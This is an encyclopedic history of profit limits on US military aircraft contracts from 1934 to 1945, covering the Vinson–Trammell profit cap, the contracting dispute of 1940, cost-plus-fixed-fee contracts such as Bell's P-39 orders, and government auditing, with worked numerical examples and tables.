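# Profit limits and contract renegotiation in US military aircraft manufacturing

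## Why wartime aircraft were hard to price

Between 1934 and 1945 the United States government bought its military aircraft from privately owned companies, and Congress repeatedly tried to limit their profits, beginning with a percentage cap. During the war, Army and Navy officials widely used contracts that repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee. From 1942 they also practiced renegotiation, reviewing a company's war business after the fact, usually a year at a time, and taking back the profits they judged excessive. The practical difficulty behind all three methods was that nobody in 1940 could set a fair price for a bomber, because nobody could predict with much accuracy what it would cost once a factory was building hundreds of them.

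A contract price consists of cost and profit. Cost is what the company spends on labor, materials, overhead and subcontractors (firms that supply parts or work to the company holding the government contract). Profit is the rest. The three basic kinds of contract differ in who gains or loses when cost is higher or lower than both sides expected.

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum, and the company keeps any profit or bears any loss. Under a cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contract, the government repays the company's costs and adds a percentage of them as profit, so a company that spends more earns more. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the costs its rules allow and adds a dollar fee that the two sides set in advance from the estimated cost.

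Suppose they expect an aircraft to cost $100,000 and agree that $10,000 is a reasonable profit. The company's profit then depends on the contract as follows:

| Actual cost | Fixed price of $110,000 | Cost plus 10% of cost | Cost plus fixed fee of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $40,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $130,000 | loss of $20,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 |

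According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the postwar aircraft industry, officials after 1945 could estimate costs early in a program only to within 30% in either direction. With a fixed price, an error that large can make a company rich or ruin it. A fixed fee removes that danger, but it also removes most of the company's reason to economize.

### Why competitive bidding failed

In peacetime the government relied mainly on competitive bidding to hold prices down. Officials advertised what they wanted and bought from the lowest bidder. Hensel and McClung, two wartime Navy procurement lawyers, pointed out in *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War* that the munitions market usually favors buyers in peacetime and sellers in war. Once the government wants everything that every plant can make, bidders know that even the highest bid will get an order.

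The United States had faced the same pricing problem in 1917. Army and Navy agencies continued for a while to buy from the lowest bidder, but they competed with one another for the same goods, which raised prices and left some agencies with too much and others with too little. Wages and material prices rose so quickly that contractors refused to quote a fixed sum. The head of the War Department's Construction Division wrote in 1919 that "no sane man" would do so, except as a gamble with an excessive margin for contingencies. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the remark sympathetically in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), a case about ships ordered during the First World War.

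Competitive bidding had worked poorly for aircraft even in peacetime. The Lampert committee, a congressional inquiry into aviation, recommended that Congress let the services buy engines and instruments without competitive bids and that it recognize companies' rights in their designs (U.S. Naval Institute, 1926). A company that had paid to develop an airplane could otherwise lose the production order to a rival that had not.

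The law required the Air Corps, the Army's air arm, to use competitive bidding until Congress authorized negotiated contracts in July 1940. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, describes how Army planners had before then surveyed some 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked about half for particular kinds of munitions, but had no right to place orders accordingly. Negotiation let officials choose the factory, but they still had to work out what to pay. Manufacturers argued that summer that rising wages and material prices made accurate estimates impossible, and that the change to mass production added to the uncertainty.

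### The learning curve

One large source of pricing error was that the cost of an airplane falls in a regular pattern as a factory builds more of them. T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of this pattern in 1936. Under his rule, the average cost of all the units built so far falls by a constant percentage each time the total quantity produced doubles (Ahern and Ritschel 2025). Analysts also apply the rule to the cost of the individual unit, which is easier to follow. On an 80% curve, if the first aircraft costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The cost of aircraft number *n* is the first aircraft's cost multiplied by *n* to the power −0.32.

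Suppose officials and the company take the average cost of the first two aircraft, 90, add 10% for profit, and fix a price of 99 for each of the next six. The company receives 594, but on the same curve those six aircraft cost about 355 to build. Its profit is about two-thirds of cost instead of the 10% both sides intended. The company could earn this much without cheating anyone or being especially well managed.

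The name "learning curve" suggests workers getting faster at their jobs, but that is only part of the explanation, so *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* prefers "progress curve". In 1939 skilled mechanics still assembled each airplane from the floor up and adjusted the parts until they fitted. By 1944 moving assembly lines and precision tools let companies employ large numbers of unskilled workers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have often interpreted the link between output and cost as causal. This is hard to test with wartime production because output, tooling and experience all grew together. The cause made little difference to the price of a signed contract, but it mattered a good deal in the argument over who had earned the saving, since the government paid for most of the new plant.

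*The Production Record*, the official history's chapter on output, gives the labor hours that particular plants needed for one complete airframe (the aircraft's structure), counting subcontracted work and the installation of engines and equipment. It also gives the average unit cost of each model:

| Aircraft | Hours, Jan. 1943 | Hours, Jan. 1944 | Unit cost, 1942 | Unit cost, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
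| B-17 heavy bomber | 35,400 | 18,600 | $258,949 | $204,370 |
| B-25 medium bomber | 14,800 | 10,700 | $153,396 | $142,194 |
| P-38 fighter | 14,800 | 9,600 | $120,407 | $97,147 |
| P-47 fighter | 22,200 | 9,100 | $105,594 | $85,578 |
| C-54 transport | 142,100 | 62,600 | $370,492 | $285,113 |

Labor hours per aircraft fell much faster than unit costs. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labor in a B-17 by 47% in one year, while the bomber's unit cost fell by 21% in two years. Part of the gap arose because hourly earnings rose by more than half between early 1941 and mid-1944, and most models became larger and carried more armor and equipment. These figures cannot show how much of the remaining gap was profit, because they do not separate a company's costs from its profit. The official history also attributes part of the decline in unit cost to constant supervision and renegotiation of contracts.

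The manufacturers' trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America, reported a steeper fall in *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, a 1944 brief arguing that officials should leave the companies more profit. It put the price of a B-17 at about $270,000 in 1941 and $125,000 in 1944. The brief does not define what that price covers, so the two sets of figures may not count the same things.

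According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, President Roosevelt told Congress in January 1939 that large orders should "materially reduce the unit cost." But a price negotiator needed to know how quickly the unit cost of a particular model in a particular plant would fall as output grew, and design changes kept changing that rate.

### The scale of the expansion

Before 1939 an order for fifty airplanes counted as large. American companies built fewer than 6,500 aircraft in 1939, most of them civilian, and more than 85,000 in 1943, almost all of them military. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. The services accepted their 500th B-17 in April 1942 and had taken 12,677 by August 1945, so the cumulative total for this one model, built at several plants, doubled more than four times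 in that period.

The established companies did most of this work. Eleven of them delivered over 70% of the aircraft that the services accepted between July 1940 and August 1945. By the Chamber's figures, aircraft output rose from an annual rate of $260 million in 1939 to more than $11 billion in 1943. (The Chamber called this a sixty-fold expansion for the prewar manufacturers; its totals for the industry imply something nearer forty-two.)

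The companies' own capital grew far less. The government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting factories, and the Chamber described the industry's financial structure in 1943 as not much above its modest 1939 level. It cited a Harvard Business School study of eleven major manufacturers, which found that at the end of 1942 the average company held $1.09 in cash, inventory and other current assets for every dollar it owed in the short term, compared with $2.20 for similar companies outside aviation.

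Aircraft manufacturers had little capital relative to their sales, which magnified the effect of every pricing error. For example, a hypothetical company with sales of $200 million and a net worth (assets minus debts) of $10 million would double its net worth in a year, before tax, if it made a 5% profit on sales, and lose all of it if it made a 5% loss. Manufacturers could therefore describe their profits as tiny relative to sales while critics described the same profits as enormous relative to net worth, and both would be correct.

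### Cost-plus contracts in the First World War

Officials had already tried paying manufacturers their costs plus a percentage of those costs. Roser (1984), in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts*, traces this type of contract from the building trades into war procurement. It let companies start work before the drawings were finished, and it made manufacturers willing to take on products they had never made. The Navy's paymaster listed airplanes among the goods that called for such contracts.

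The Army used various cost-plus terms for much of its aircraft program. In September 1917 it gave the Dayton Wright Airplane Company, then in its sixth month, a cost-plus contract for 4,000 bombers, according to From Balloons to Drones, an air-power history site. Six companies received orders for 22,000 Liberty aircraft engines at cost plus a fixed profit, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*.

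As early as July 1917, a conference of government departments warned that percentage contracts tempted a contractor to inflate its own costs and those of its subcontractors, and recommended a fixed fee instead. The following year Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, investigated the aircraft program for the Attorney General. He reported that cost-plus contracts "lead to waste, foster abuses" and impose an almost intolerable burden of cost accounting. Apart from Hughes's own findings, testimony indexed in the *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation* from his inquiry (1919) includes statements by a witness named Brown that Dayton Wright wanted the government to pay for tennis courts and baseball suits, and that the government had supplied 53 accountants to a single New Jersey manufacturer.

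Some agencies tried to restore the incentive to cut costs by adding a bonus for savings. Bethlehem's shipbuilding contracts paid actual cost, a fixed profit, and half of any savings below the estimated cost. This arrangement rewarded high estimates as well as efficient work. Bethlehem claimed about $24 million in profit on costs of $109 million, or 22%, and the courts found no fraud in its estimates. Checking the estimates did not obviously help, since the U.S. Supreme Court noted that profits were higher on contracts whose estimates the government had checked than on those it had accepted unchecked.

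Both military departments also limited profit to 10% of actual cost in a number of cost-plus contracts. Hensel and McClung found that the limits had no effect and that apparently nobody tried to recover the excess profit. The Court called the 10% figure illusory and cited Hughes for the point that most wartime aircraft production had carried profits well above Bethlehem's 22%. The government could also issue compulsory orders at a price it set, but these covered only a limited share of its purchases.

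The government ultimately relied on a wartime excess-profits tax, which applied to income above a normal level based on prewar earnings or invested capital. The Treasury later estimated that taxes took about 70% of the wartime increase in profits, while a Senate committee under Gerald Nye put the share at 44%. By either estimate, companies kept a substantial part of the increase. The 10% limit had shown that a contractual profit ceiling does little unless someone audits the costs and collects the excess.

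### Low cost and public confidence

Bethlehem made a 22% profit, but the courts accepted a finding that the government paid less for its ships than for comparable ships from other builders. The high profit alone therefore did not show overcharging. Justice Frank Murphy agreed that the government must honor the bargain but still thought such profits "injurious to public confidence and public morale."

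Hensel and McClung distinguish limits on price, which are meant to keep down the cost of the war, from limits on profit, which are mainly meant to protect morale, because soldiers and taxpayers will not put up with a few contractors growing rich from the war. The two aims can conflict. A company that builds an aircraft for 80 and earns 16 charges the government 96, while one that spends 100 and earns 8 charges 108. The second company looks more patriotic because it earns less, but its aircraft costs the government more. Hensel and McClung considered cost by far the more important concern, which reflects their job as wartime procurement officials, but they admitted that the public did not see it that way.

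A direct limit on price carries a different risk, that nobody will sell. In 1897 Congress set a maximum of $300 a ton for naval armor plate, for which the Navy had been paying $574 to $671. The manufacturers refused to make it. Congress raised the limit to $400 during the war with Spain, but lowered it in 1899, and the manufacturers refused again. In 1900 Congress left the price to the Secretary of the Navy's judgment.

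The laws of the 1930s and 1940s mixed the two aims. Under renegotiation, for example, officials could recover profits a company had already earned, which answered the complaint about war fortunes, and could also lower the price of future deliveries, a step called repricing, which bore on cost. The main steps were these:

- 1934: Congress passes the Vinson–Trammell Act, with a percentage cap on profits from naval ships and aircraft.
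- 1939: Congress sets the cap for aircraft at 12% of cost.
- June 28, 1940: Congress lowers the aircraft cap to 8%.
- July 1940: Congress authorizes negotiated contracts in place of competitive bidding.
- October 8, 1940: an excess-profits tax replaces the fixed cap.
- April 28, 1942: Congress creates renegotiation, in section 403 of the Sixth Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Act.
- February 1944: Congress revises the renegotiation law and lists the factors officials must weigh.
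- 1948: the U.S. Supreme Court upholds renegotiation as an exercise of Congress's war powers.

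## The Vinson–Trammell cap on aircraft profits, 1934–1940

Congress adopted the percentage cap as a condition of naval rearmament. In 1934 the Navy asked for money to build up to the strength that international treaties allowed, and the debate turned to the fortunes companies had made in the First World War. That March the House had also ordered an inquiry into alleged profiteering on government contracts, particularly for Army aircraft. When the U.S. Congress (1934) authorized the new ships and aircraft on March 27, it limited the builders' profit to 10% of the contract price. The law became known as the Vinson–Trammell Act, after Representative Carl Vinson of the House Naval Affairs Committee and Senator Park Trammell.

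### How the 1934 rule worked

The cap applied to contracts above $10,000 for all or part of a naval ship or aircraft. A contractor had to make its subcontractors accept the same conditions on orders above $10,000, and it could not split an order to get under the threshold. The Attorney General ruled that the cap covered only new construction, not replacement parts for repairs, according to a Treasury statement in the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942). The law did not cover Army aircraft for its first five years.

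Any profit above 10% of the price belonged to the United States. After finishing a job, the contractor sent the Secretary of the Navy a sworn report of the price, the cost, and the profit, both in dollars and as a percentage of the price. A copy went to the Treasury, where the Commissioner of Internal Revenue worked out what the company owed. The Navy, the Treasury and authorized committees of Congress could all inspect the plant and the books. If the company did not pay voluntarily, the Treasury could collect the money the way it collected income tax.

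Congress let the company credit its income tax on profit above the limit against what it owed under the cap, so it did not pay twice on the same profit. Suppose an aircraft contract paid $100,000 and cost $80,000 to perform. The company could keep $10,000 of its $20,000 profit, before income tax on that share, and owed the government the other $10,000. If its income tax on the excess $10,000 came to $1,500, it paid $8,500 more, for a total of $10,000.

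The 1934 law also gave officials some leverage before they signed a contract. Congress required government factories to build at least 10% of new naval aircraft, although the President could suspend this requirement if the factories could not meet it. The President could also move work to government plants if bidders colluded, or if the only company able to make a particular aircraft quoted more than its cost plus the reasonable profit defined by the cap. Officials could therefore use the 10% profit cap to judge some quotations as well as to recover money later.

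### Pooling and carry-forwards

At first the Treasury applied the cap to each contract separately. A company that made 20% on one airplane order and lost money on the next had to pay back the excess from the first and bear the whole loss on the second. In June 1936 Congress let companies pool all the contracts they completed in a tax year. A company with a net loss for the year could set it against the next year's excess profit. Congress also exempted certain scientific equipment, such as instruments for navigation and fire control.

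In April 1939, as the Army's aircraft program began to grow, Congress extended the cap to Army aircraft and raised it to 12% for both Army and Navy aircraft. The cap for ships stayed at 10%. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* describes these percentages as shares of cost, but the statute set them as shares of the contract price, which allowed somewhat more profit.

Aircraft companies could now also carry forward losses, and any shortfall below the 12% limit, for four years. For example, a company that earned 7% on $1 million of aircraft contracts fell $50,000 short of the limit and could keep an extra $50,000 of profit over the next four years. This brought the cap closer to a limit on average profit over several years. But losses could not be carried back, so a company that paid over excess profit in 1939 and lost money in 1940 got no refund.

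### The 1940 rule and the penalty for saving money

On June 28, 1940, after the fall of France, Congress cut the limit for both ships and aircraft to 8% of the contract price or 8.7% of the cost, whichever was lower. It also raised the threshold to $25,000 for the duration of the national emergency. The cost test did not apply to cost-plus-fixed-fee prime contracts, whose fees Congress limited separately.

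The two percentages describe almost the same profit. If profit is a share *p* of the price, cost is the remaining share, 1 − *p*, so profit as a share of cost is *p*/(1 − *p*). A cap of 10% of price therefore equals 11.1% of cost, 12% equals 13.6%, and 8% equals 8.7%.

The two tests agree only when a company's profit is right at the limit. Once the company brings its cost below that point, 8% of a fixed price stays the same while 8.7% of cost keeps falling. On a contract with a price of 100, the company would keep the following profit before income tax:

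| Cost | Profit before the cap | Kept under the 1939 rule (12% of price) | Kept under the June 1940 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 92 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 88 | 12 | 12 | 7.66 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 6.96 |
| 70 | 30 | 12 | 6.09 |

Under the 1939 rule, a company had no reason to cut its cost below 88, because it kept 12 either way. Under the 1940 rule, cutting the cost from 92 to 80 lowered the company's profit from 8 to 6.96 and the government's final payment from 100 to 86.96. In this range, a fixed-price contract had turned into cost plus 8.7% of cost, the kind of contract officials had condemned in 1917.

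The Treasury's regulations of August 1940, T.D. 5000, whose cost rules stayed in use after the cap ended, include a worked example. A company completes two fixed-price contracts in 1941. One pays $200,000 and costs $155,000, and the other pays $40,000 and costs $45,000, so the combined profit is $40,000. The allowed profit is $17,400 under the cost test and $19,200 under the price test, and the lower figure applies. The company can add a $2,500 loss and a $1,000 profit shortfall from 1940, so it can keep $20,900. That leaves an excess of $19,100. After a credit for an assumed $4,500 of income tax, the company owes $14,600.

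The same two contracts show how much each amendment mattered. If both were for naval aircraft, the excess profit, before any carry-forward or tax credit, would be:

| Rule | Profit allowed | Excess profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1934: 10% of price, each contract separately | $20,000 on the first, none on the second | $25,000 |
| 1936: 10% of price, contracts pooled | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| 1939: 12% of price, contracts pooled | $28,800 | $11,200 |
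| June 1940: 8% of price or 8.7% of cost, pooled | $17,400 | $22,600 |

The June amendment doubled what the companies owed on this business in the same summer that the government asked them to accept far larger orders.

### Why a cap raises the price a company needs

A profit cap takes away large gains but leaves the company with its losses, so it matters most when cost is hard to predict. Suppose a company quotes 100 for an aircraft that it expects to cost 92, and the true cost is equally likely to be 64 or 120, which is the error of about 30% either way mentioned earlier. Without a cap, the company makes 36 or loses 20, an average profit of 8. With profit capped at 12% of the price, it makes 12 or loses 20, an average loss of 4. Under the June 1940 rule, it makes 5.6 or loses 20, an average loss of 7.2.

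Pooling solves this problem for a company that has many contracts with unrelated errors in their cost estimates. If it completes one aircraft of each kind in the same year, its total price is 200 and its total cost 184, and it keeps the whole profit of 16. But many companies in 1940 took one very large order for a new model, so most of their business depended on a single estimate. They could carry a loss forward, but this helped only if they made excess profits later.

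The obvious response is to quote a higher price. At a price of about 130, the company in this example makes a profit even if the aircraft costs 120, and if the cost turns out to be 64, it pays back the excess. In either case, the government's final payment is close to cost plus 8.7%. The cap therefore gives the company a reason to build a large safety margin into its price, and that margin leaves it little reason to control its costs.

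### The contracting dispute of summer 1940

According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the aircraft companies had expanded under the 12% cap but promptly refused to sign government contracts when Congress lowered it to 8%. Air Corps officers had been ready to negotiate since June 15. In August, seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. In the 100 days to August 20, it had ordered only 343 combat aircraft.

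The Navy also had trouble placing orders. *Arms Production* (1940), a wire report from Washington on August 20 in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, reported that the two services had been unable to order 5,725 airplanes, along with guns for 28 destroyers, because manufacturers objected to the profit limits. Navy chiefs told the Appropriations Committee that manufacturers preferred to sell to the British Purchasing Commission, which imposed no such limits. Several committee members replied that the government should conscript industry.

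The companies also asked for a change in the tax law that would let them write off new plant over five years, or over the length of the emergency if that was shorter. They said existing rules would make them spread the cost of a new factory over 16 to 20 years, although the emergency might last only two or three and leave them with an empty building. On a $5 million factory, a five-year write-off would raise the yearly tax deduction from about $250,000 to $1 million.

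Congress had partly dealt with the problem in the June law, which let the Secretaries of War and the Navy certify special equipment and charge part of its cost to a contract before the Treasury computed the profit. But the official study *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities, May 1940 to June 1942* describes how defense officials settled on the opposite principle, that the services should keep facility costs out of supply contracts. A company that paid for its own factory then had to recover the money another way, and a low profit cap made this harder.

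The White House took the companies' side on both points. That summer, Time's *War Front* reported that the administration had agreed to write-offs of 20% a year and would ask Congress to repeal the profit cap. The House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee considered both questions, along with a new excess-profits tax, in joint hearings from August 9 to 14, published as *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940).

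Meanwhile, the shortage of orders became an issue in the presidential election. President Roosevelt spoke of 10,015 aircraft "in the process of production", while critics pointed to the 343 combat planes. Time noted that both sides were using the same facts. About a third of Roosevelt's planes were funded with the previous year's money and another third were orders that officials had not yet closed, according to Time's *Defense Week*. Most of the rest were trainers. When the Army placed its first big combat orders from 1940 funds, for 277 Boeing heavy bombers and 410 Lockheed fighters, most of the 25,674 planes Congress had funded since May were still not on order.

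Many people concluded that the aircraft industry was on strike against the government. There is good evidence that the companies were using their bargaining power. They had signed contracts under a 12% profit cap but refused to at 8%, had British orders to fall back on, and held out until they got nearly everything they wanted. Even after the settlement in October, some manufacturers with profitable British orders were not eager for government contracts. These foreign orders were a large part of the industry's strength. Secretary of War Henry Stimson said in February 1941 that without them the country would have had only a small fraction of its aircraft plants.

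But "strike" is an incomplete description, because the companies kept negotiating, and at the end of July the major ones agreed to start expanding before they had signed contracts. On August 15 the War Department authorized them to buy tools, materials and other equipment that would cost more than the new buildings. Their complaint about risk was also sound, as the arithmetic above suggests, and the military services largely sympathized with it. The services were not neutral, since they badly wanted the planes, but they had no obvious reason to invent a problem that was delaying their own program.

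Canada had a similar experience a year earlier, in 1939, when its parliament imposed a 100% tax on certain defense profits above 5% of the capital employed. According to a staff memorandum that the Senate Finance Committee printed, a member later told the House of Commons that the government had dropped the limit because it could not get manufacturers to accept contracts on those terms. In this account, the Canadian companies had no dispute over factory write-offs like the American one, which makes it more plausible that a tight cap alone was enough to stop companies from signing.

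The effects of the cap and the write-off question on the American delay still cannot be separated, because Congress settled both at nearly the same time. The 100-day count began in mid-May, six weeks before the cut to 8%, so the June law cannot explain the whole delay. Hensel and McClung accept that the limits were delaying the program, and cite the congressional debate on the tax bill.

On September 9, 1940, Congress took aircraft out of the June limit. The Treasury, which administered the cap, understood this to restore the earlier 12% limit, while Hensel and McClung describe aircraft as free of the cap. On October 8, Congress suspended the whole cap for companies subject to the new excess-profits tax, including on unfinished contracts they had already signed. Senator David Walsh, who chaired the 1942 hearings, complained that four committees had dealt with war profits over eight years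 without consulting one another, and that Congress had kept repealing its own laws as a result.

### What the cap collected

By August 31, 1942, the Treasury had assessed about $7.45 million, including interest and penalties, on contracts for naval ships and aircraft, and about $70,000 on contracts for Army aircraft. The printed accounts in the Senate Finance Committee record and the testimony of Herman Reiling, of the Bureau of Internal Revenue, agree on both amounts to within rounding. The Treasury did not separate naval aircraft from ships, so these figures don't show how much the cap collected from aircraft makers as a group.

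Navy contractors and subcontractors had filed 3,982 reports, although the Treasury had not finished with about a thousand of them. Companies reported about $6 million of excess profit, and auditors increased that by roughly a fifth, adding about $1.3 million before interest and penalties. The total averaged less than $2,000 a report.

The government collected nothing under the 8% rule, which had done much to stop aircraft orders in the summer of 1940. According to the Treasury, Congress suspended the cap before any excess profit became payable under the June 1940 amendments.

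The total was small largely because of timing. The Treasury computed the excess only when a company completed a contract, and Reiling explained that the suspension came before shipyards had finished some of the larger vessels and before some of the expansion in aircraft. The Army had been under the cap so briefly that only very small contracts were complete, and its contractors had filed just 51 reports. The most profitable contracts of the rearmament period were probably among those that escaped the cap.

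### Whether the cap held prices down

Low receipts could mean that the cap failed, or that it worked and companies never charged enough to owe anything. The second explanation is plausible because a company that had to return any profit above 10% had less to gain from quoting a high price, and under competitive bidding it could lose the order by doing so. A sole supplier also knew that the President could give its work to a government factory.

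The reports of Gerald Nye's Senate committee are a poor guide to how the cap worked, because they came out in 1935 and 1936, too early to show the results for ships and aircraft that took years to build. The Senate had set up the committee about two weeks after the 1934 Act became law. The failures that Hensel and McClung record it as finding were those of 1917 and 1918. The committee was very critical of the profit controls of the First World War, seriously considered nationalizing the munitions industry, and recommended a comprehensive excess-profits tax in wartime.

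Hensel and McClung judged the cap itself more harshly, calling it a failure even in peacetime. They cited the small sums collected and later investigations that found very large profits at certain companies. The small sums are weak evidence, for the reasons just given. The large profits are stronger evidence, but the cap could have affected prices without preventing every large profit.

One of the investigations they cite, by Vinson's committee, surveyed Navy business and found an average profit of 7.99%, according to Time's *U.S. At War*. The totals show that this is a percentage of cost. Naval aviation contracts averaged 4.59%, and 30.78% of them lost money, mainly because of expensive changes in specifications. The highest profit on any single contract was 247%, although that contract may have been tiny, and the committee did not find the high returns shocking. Average profits on naval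 aircraft were therefore well below even the 8.7% limit. This could be because the cap kept prices low, but competitive bidding and unexpected costs would explain it equally well. Companies could also use losses on some contracts to offset excess profits on others, which would have reduced the Treasury's receipts whether or not the cap lowered prices.

Receipts may also have been low because a company already above the limit could spend more at the government's expense. On a contract with a price of 100, a cost of 80 and a 10% cap, it could add 10 of engineering work or overhead, still keep a profit of 10, and have no excess left by the time it filed its report. Robert Eichholz, a Treasury tax lawyer, told the Senate Finance Committee that contractors could charge to government work any number of expenses that might benefit them later. He added that the government probably did not have enough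 accountants to check them all thoroughly.

A better test would compare the prices of naval and Army aircraft between 1934 and 1939, when the cap applied only to naval contracts and the same manufacturers often supplied both services. Hensel and McClung's verdict does not rest on such a comparison, and without one the claim that the cap held prices down is plausible but unproven. The case against the cap is stronger on incentives, where it follows from how the cap was calculated, than on the amount of money collected.

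A single percentage also treated very different companies alike. In their *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943), the three departments and the Maritime Commission compared a company that had developed a product over many years with its own money to a second company that received a new plant from the government and the designs from the first. A flat cap allowed both the same rate of profit. If the second company lacked skill and its costs were twice as high, a cap based on cost might let it earn twice as much.

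The cap also did not depend on a company's capital. Under an 8% cap on price, the hypothetical company described earlier, with sales of $200 million and a net worth of $10 million, could have kept $16 million in pre-tax profit in a year, or 160% of its net worth. The percentage was low enough to worry a manufacturer that might lose money on a new bomber, but it would have allowed the kind of war fortune Congress had set out to prevent once production was running smoothly.

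In September 1942, Vinson still favored a direct statutory limit. He wrote to the Finance Committee's chairman that it was the only effective way to control war profits, and objected to giving department heads arbitrary power over them. Eichholz told the committee the following week that a flat limit was essentially a 100% tax on everything above it, and that even a 90% tax was better because it left the contractor some reason to keep costs down. The Act stayed on the books, and the President or Congress could revive it. Decades later GAO, the congressional audit agency, was still calling it "outdated, inequitable, and unworkable".

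## Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts

The profit cap had alarmed aircraft companies because they still bore the whole loss if a contract cost more than they expected. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract removed most of that risk and, unlike the percentage contracts of the First World War, did not reward higher spending.

The law limited the fee to a percentage of the estimated cost. Congress set the limit at 10% for certain Navy contracts in April 1939. Executive Order 9001, which President Roosevelt signed in December 1941, set it at 7% for war contracts and prohibited cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts.

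### Bell's contracts for the P-39

Bell Aircraft, which began business in 1935, built the P-39 Airacobra, a single-engine fighter. The United States Court of Claims' *Bell Aircraft Corp. v. United States* (1951) describes its contracts in unusual detail, because Bell had sued for $2.3 million of costs that the Army refused to repay. Bell had at first sold the P-39 to the Army and to Britain at fixed prices. From August 1941 the Army ordered it under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, of which these were the first three:

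| Date | Aircraft, including equivalent spare parts | Estimated cost | Fee | Fee as share of estimate | Fee per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 14, 1941 | 1,980 | $70,960,740 | $4,257,644 | 6% | $2,150 |
| Sept. 10, 1941 | 412 | $14,985,926 | $899,156 | 6% | $2,182 |
| June 29, 1942 | 2,700 | $88,670,000 | $3,546,800 | 4% | $1,314 |

A fourth contract also carried a 4% fee. All four fees were below the 7% limit, and the fee per aircraft fell by almost 40% in less than a year.

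The court's figures imply that the four contracts eventually came to about $320 million. All of Bell's fixed-price production contracts for the fighter, including the British ones, came to $71 million. Fixed-fee contracts therefore made up about four-fifths of the value of these orders, although the government ended three of the four before Bell had delivered everything. Two other large manufacturers, Consolidated Vultee (which built the B-24 bomber) and Nash-Kelvinator (which made aircraft engines and propellers), also had fixed-fee contracts with the Navy.

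The estimates covered only Bell's part of the aircraft. The government supplied the engine, propeller, guns, wheels and various instruments, so Bell earned no fee on them. *The Production Record* puts the average cost of a P-39 in 1942 at $69,534, about twice the estimated cost of Bell's work, and the government-supplied equipment probably accounts for much of the difference.

Bell's estimate may still have been generous. Its fixed-price aircraft sold for an average of about $40,200 and, going by the profit the court reports, cost Bell about $29,900 each. The August 1941 estimate allowed about $35,800, a fifth more than that cost, for the same basic type of aircraft. If the actual cost had stayed at $29,900, the 6% fee would have come to 7.2% of it. These figures don't prove that Bell padded its estimate, because wages were rising, the design kept changing, and nobody yet knew the final cost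 of the fixed-price aircraft, most of which Bell delivered in 1941 and 1942.

### From voucher to payment

Bell normally paid its workers and suppliers first, then claimed the money back by sending the government a voucher supported by the original payrolls and paid invoices. A resident auditor, who worked at the plant for the government, examined the voucher and made a recommendation. The contracting officer, who managed the contract for the Army, then decided whether to approve the expense. If it was approved, a finance officer paid it.

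The War Department's manual *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946), based on a May 1942 directive, instructed auditors to check whether the contract allowed each expense and whether the company had incurred it. For expenses that belonged directly to the contract, such as the wages of a P-39 assembler, they also had to check that the company had paid them.

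Overhead was harder to audit because a factory's management and maintenance might serve several contracts at once, and the auditor had to judge whether the company had divided the expense fairly. A company that also had fixed-price contracts had a reason to charge their overhead to its fixed-fee work, because the government would repay the expense and the company would keep more profit.

Auditors could make some checks only while the work was going on. They walked the factory floor to compare the workforce with the time records, watched paymasters hand out wages, and looked for idle equipment. Under the manual, they were to test a selection of transactions rather than all of them, and to test more if the company's own controls were weak.

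Slow payment could cause serious trouble for aircraft manufacturers because they had little capital. A company that spent $10 million a month and waited two months for repayment would need $20 million to keep going. The War Department therefore wanted auditors to help companies recover their money promptly. It allowed monthly payments toward overhead before the final amount was known, with a small margin held back in case the estimate was too high.

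However, the contract and its amendments stated a maximum cost. The auditor had to keep total repayments within that limit and warn the contracting officer if the work was going to exceed it. In practice, the government then had to add money or stop the work, and in wartime it rarely wanted to stop producing a combat aircraft.

The General Accounting Office (GAO) conducted a separate review with its own paperwork requirements. It normally insisted on the top copy of a typed invoice. If only a carbon copy was available, the contractor had to explain why in writing and certify that nobody would use another copy to claim the money twice. GAO also required copies of all purchase orders of $5,000 or more, and of smaller ones that followed a bid.

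GAO could object to a payment after the government had made it. It then suspended the amount in the finance officer's accounts, which gave that officer a strong reason to recover the money by withholding it from later payments to the company. A contractor that disagreed with the contracting officer had 30 days to appeal to the department head, whose decision was final on questions of fact. Courts could still decide questions of law, including what the contract meant.

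### Design changes and the fee

If the Army ordered a change in the aircraft, the estimated cost and the fee could both go up or down, but the fee did not change if the original estimate turned out to be wrong. For example, on a contract with a 4% fee, an authorized change that added $1 million of work might add $40,000 to the fee, while a $1 million overrun on the original work would add nothing.

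This rule preserved the difference between a fixed fee and a percentage of cost, but it also gave companies a reason to describe extra work as a change. Extra work and changes were not always easy to tell apart while an aircraft's design was still developing. In September 1942, three months after ordering 2,700 P-39Es from Bell, the Army amended the contract to replace them with a different model, the P-63. With changes this large, the two sides had to base the fee on a new estimate made halfway through the contract.

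### Which costs the government repaid

Bell's contracts defined allowable cost by reference to T.D. 5000, the regulations the Treasury had written to administer the profit cap. The definition, which affected how much profit a company had to return under the cap, determined most of the price of a fixed-fee contract because the government paid all allowable costs.

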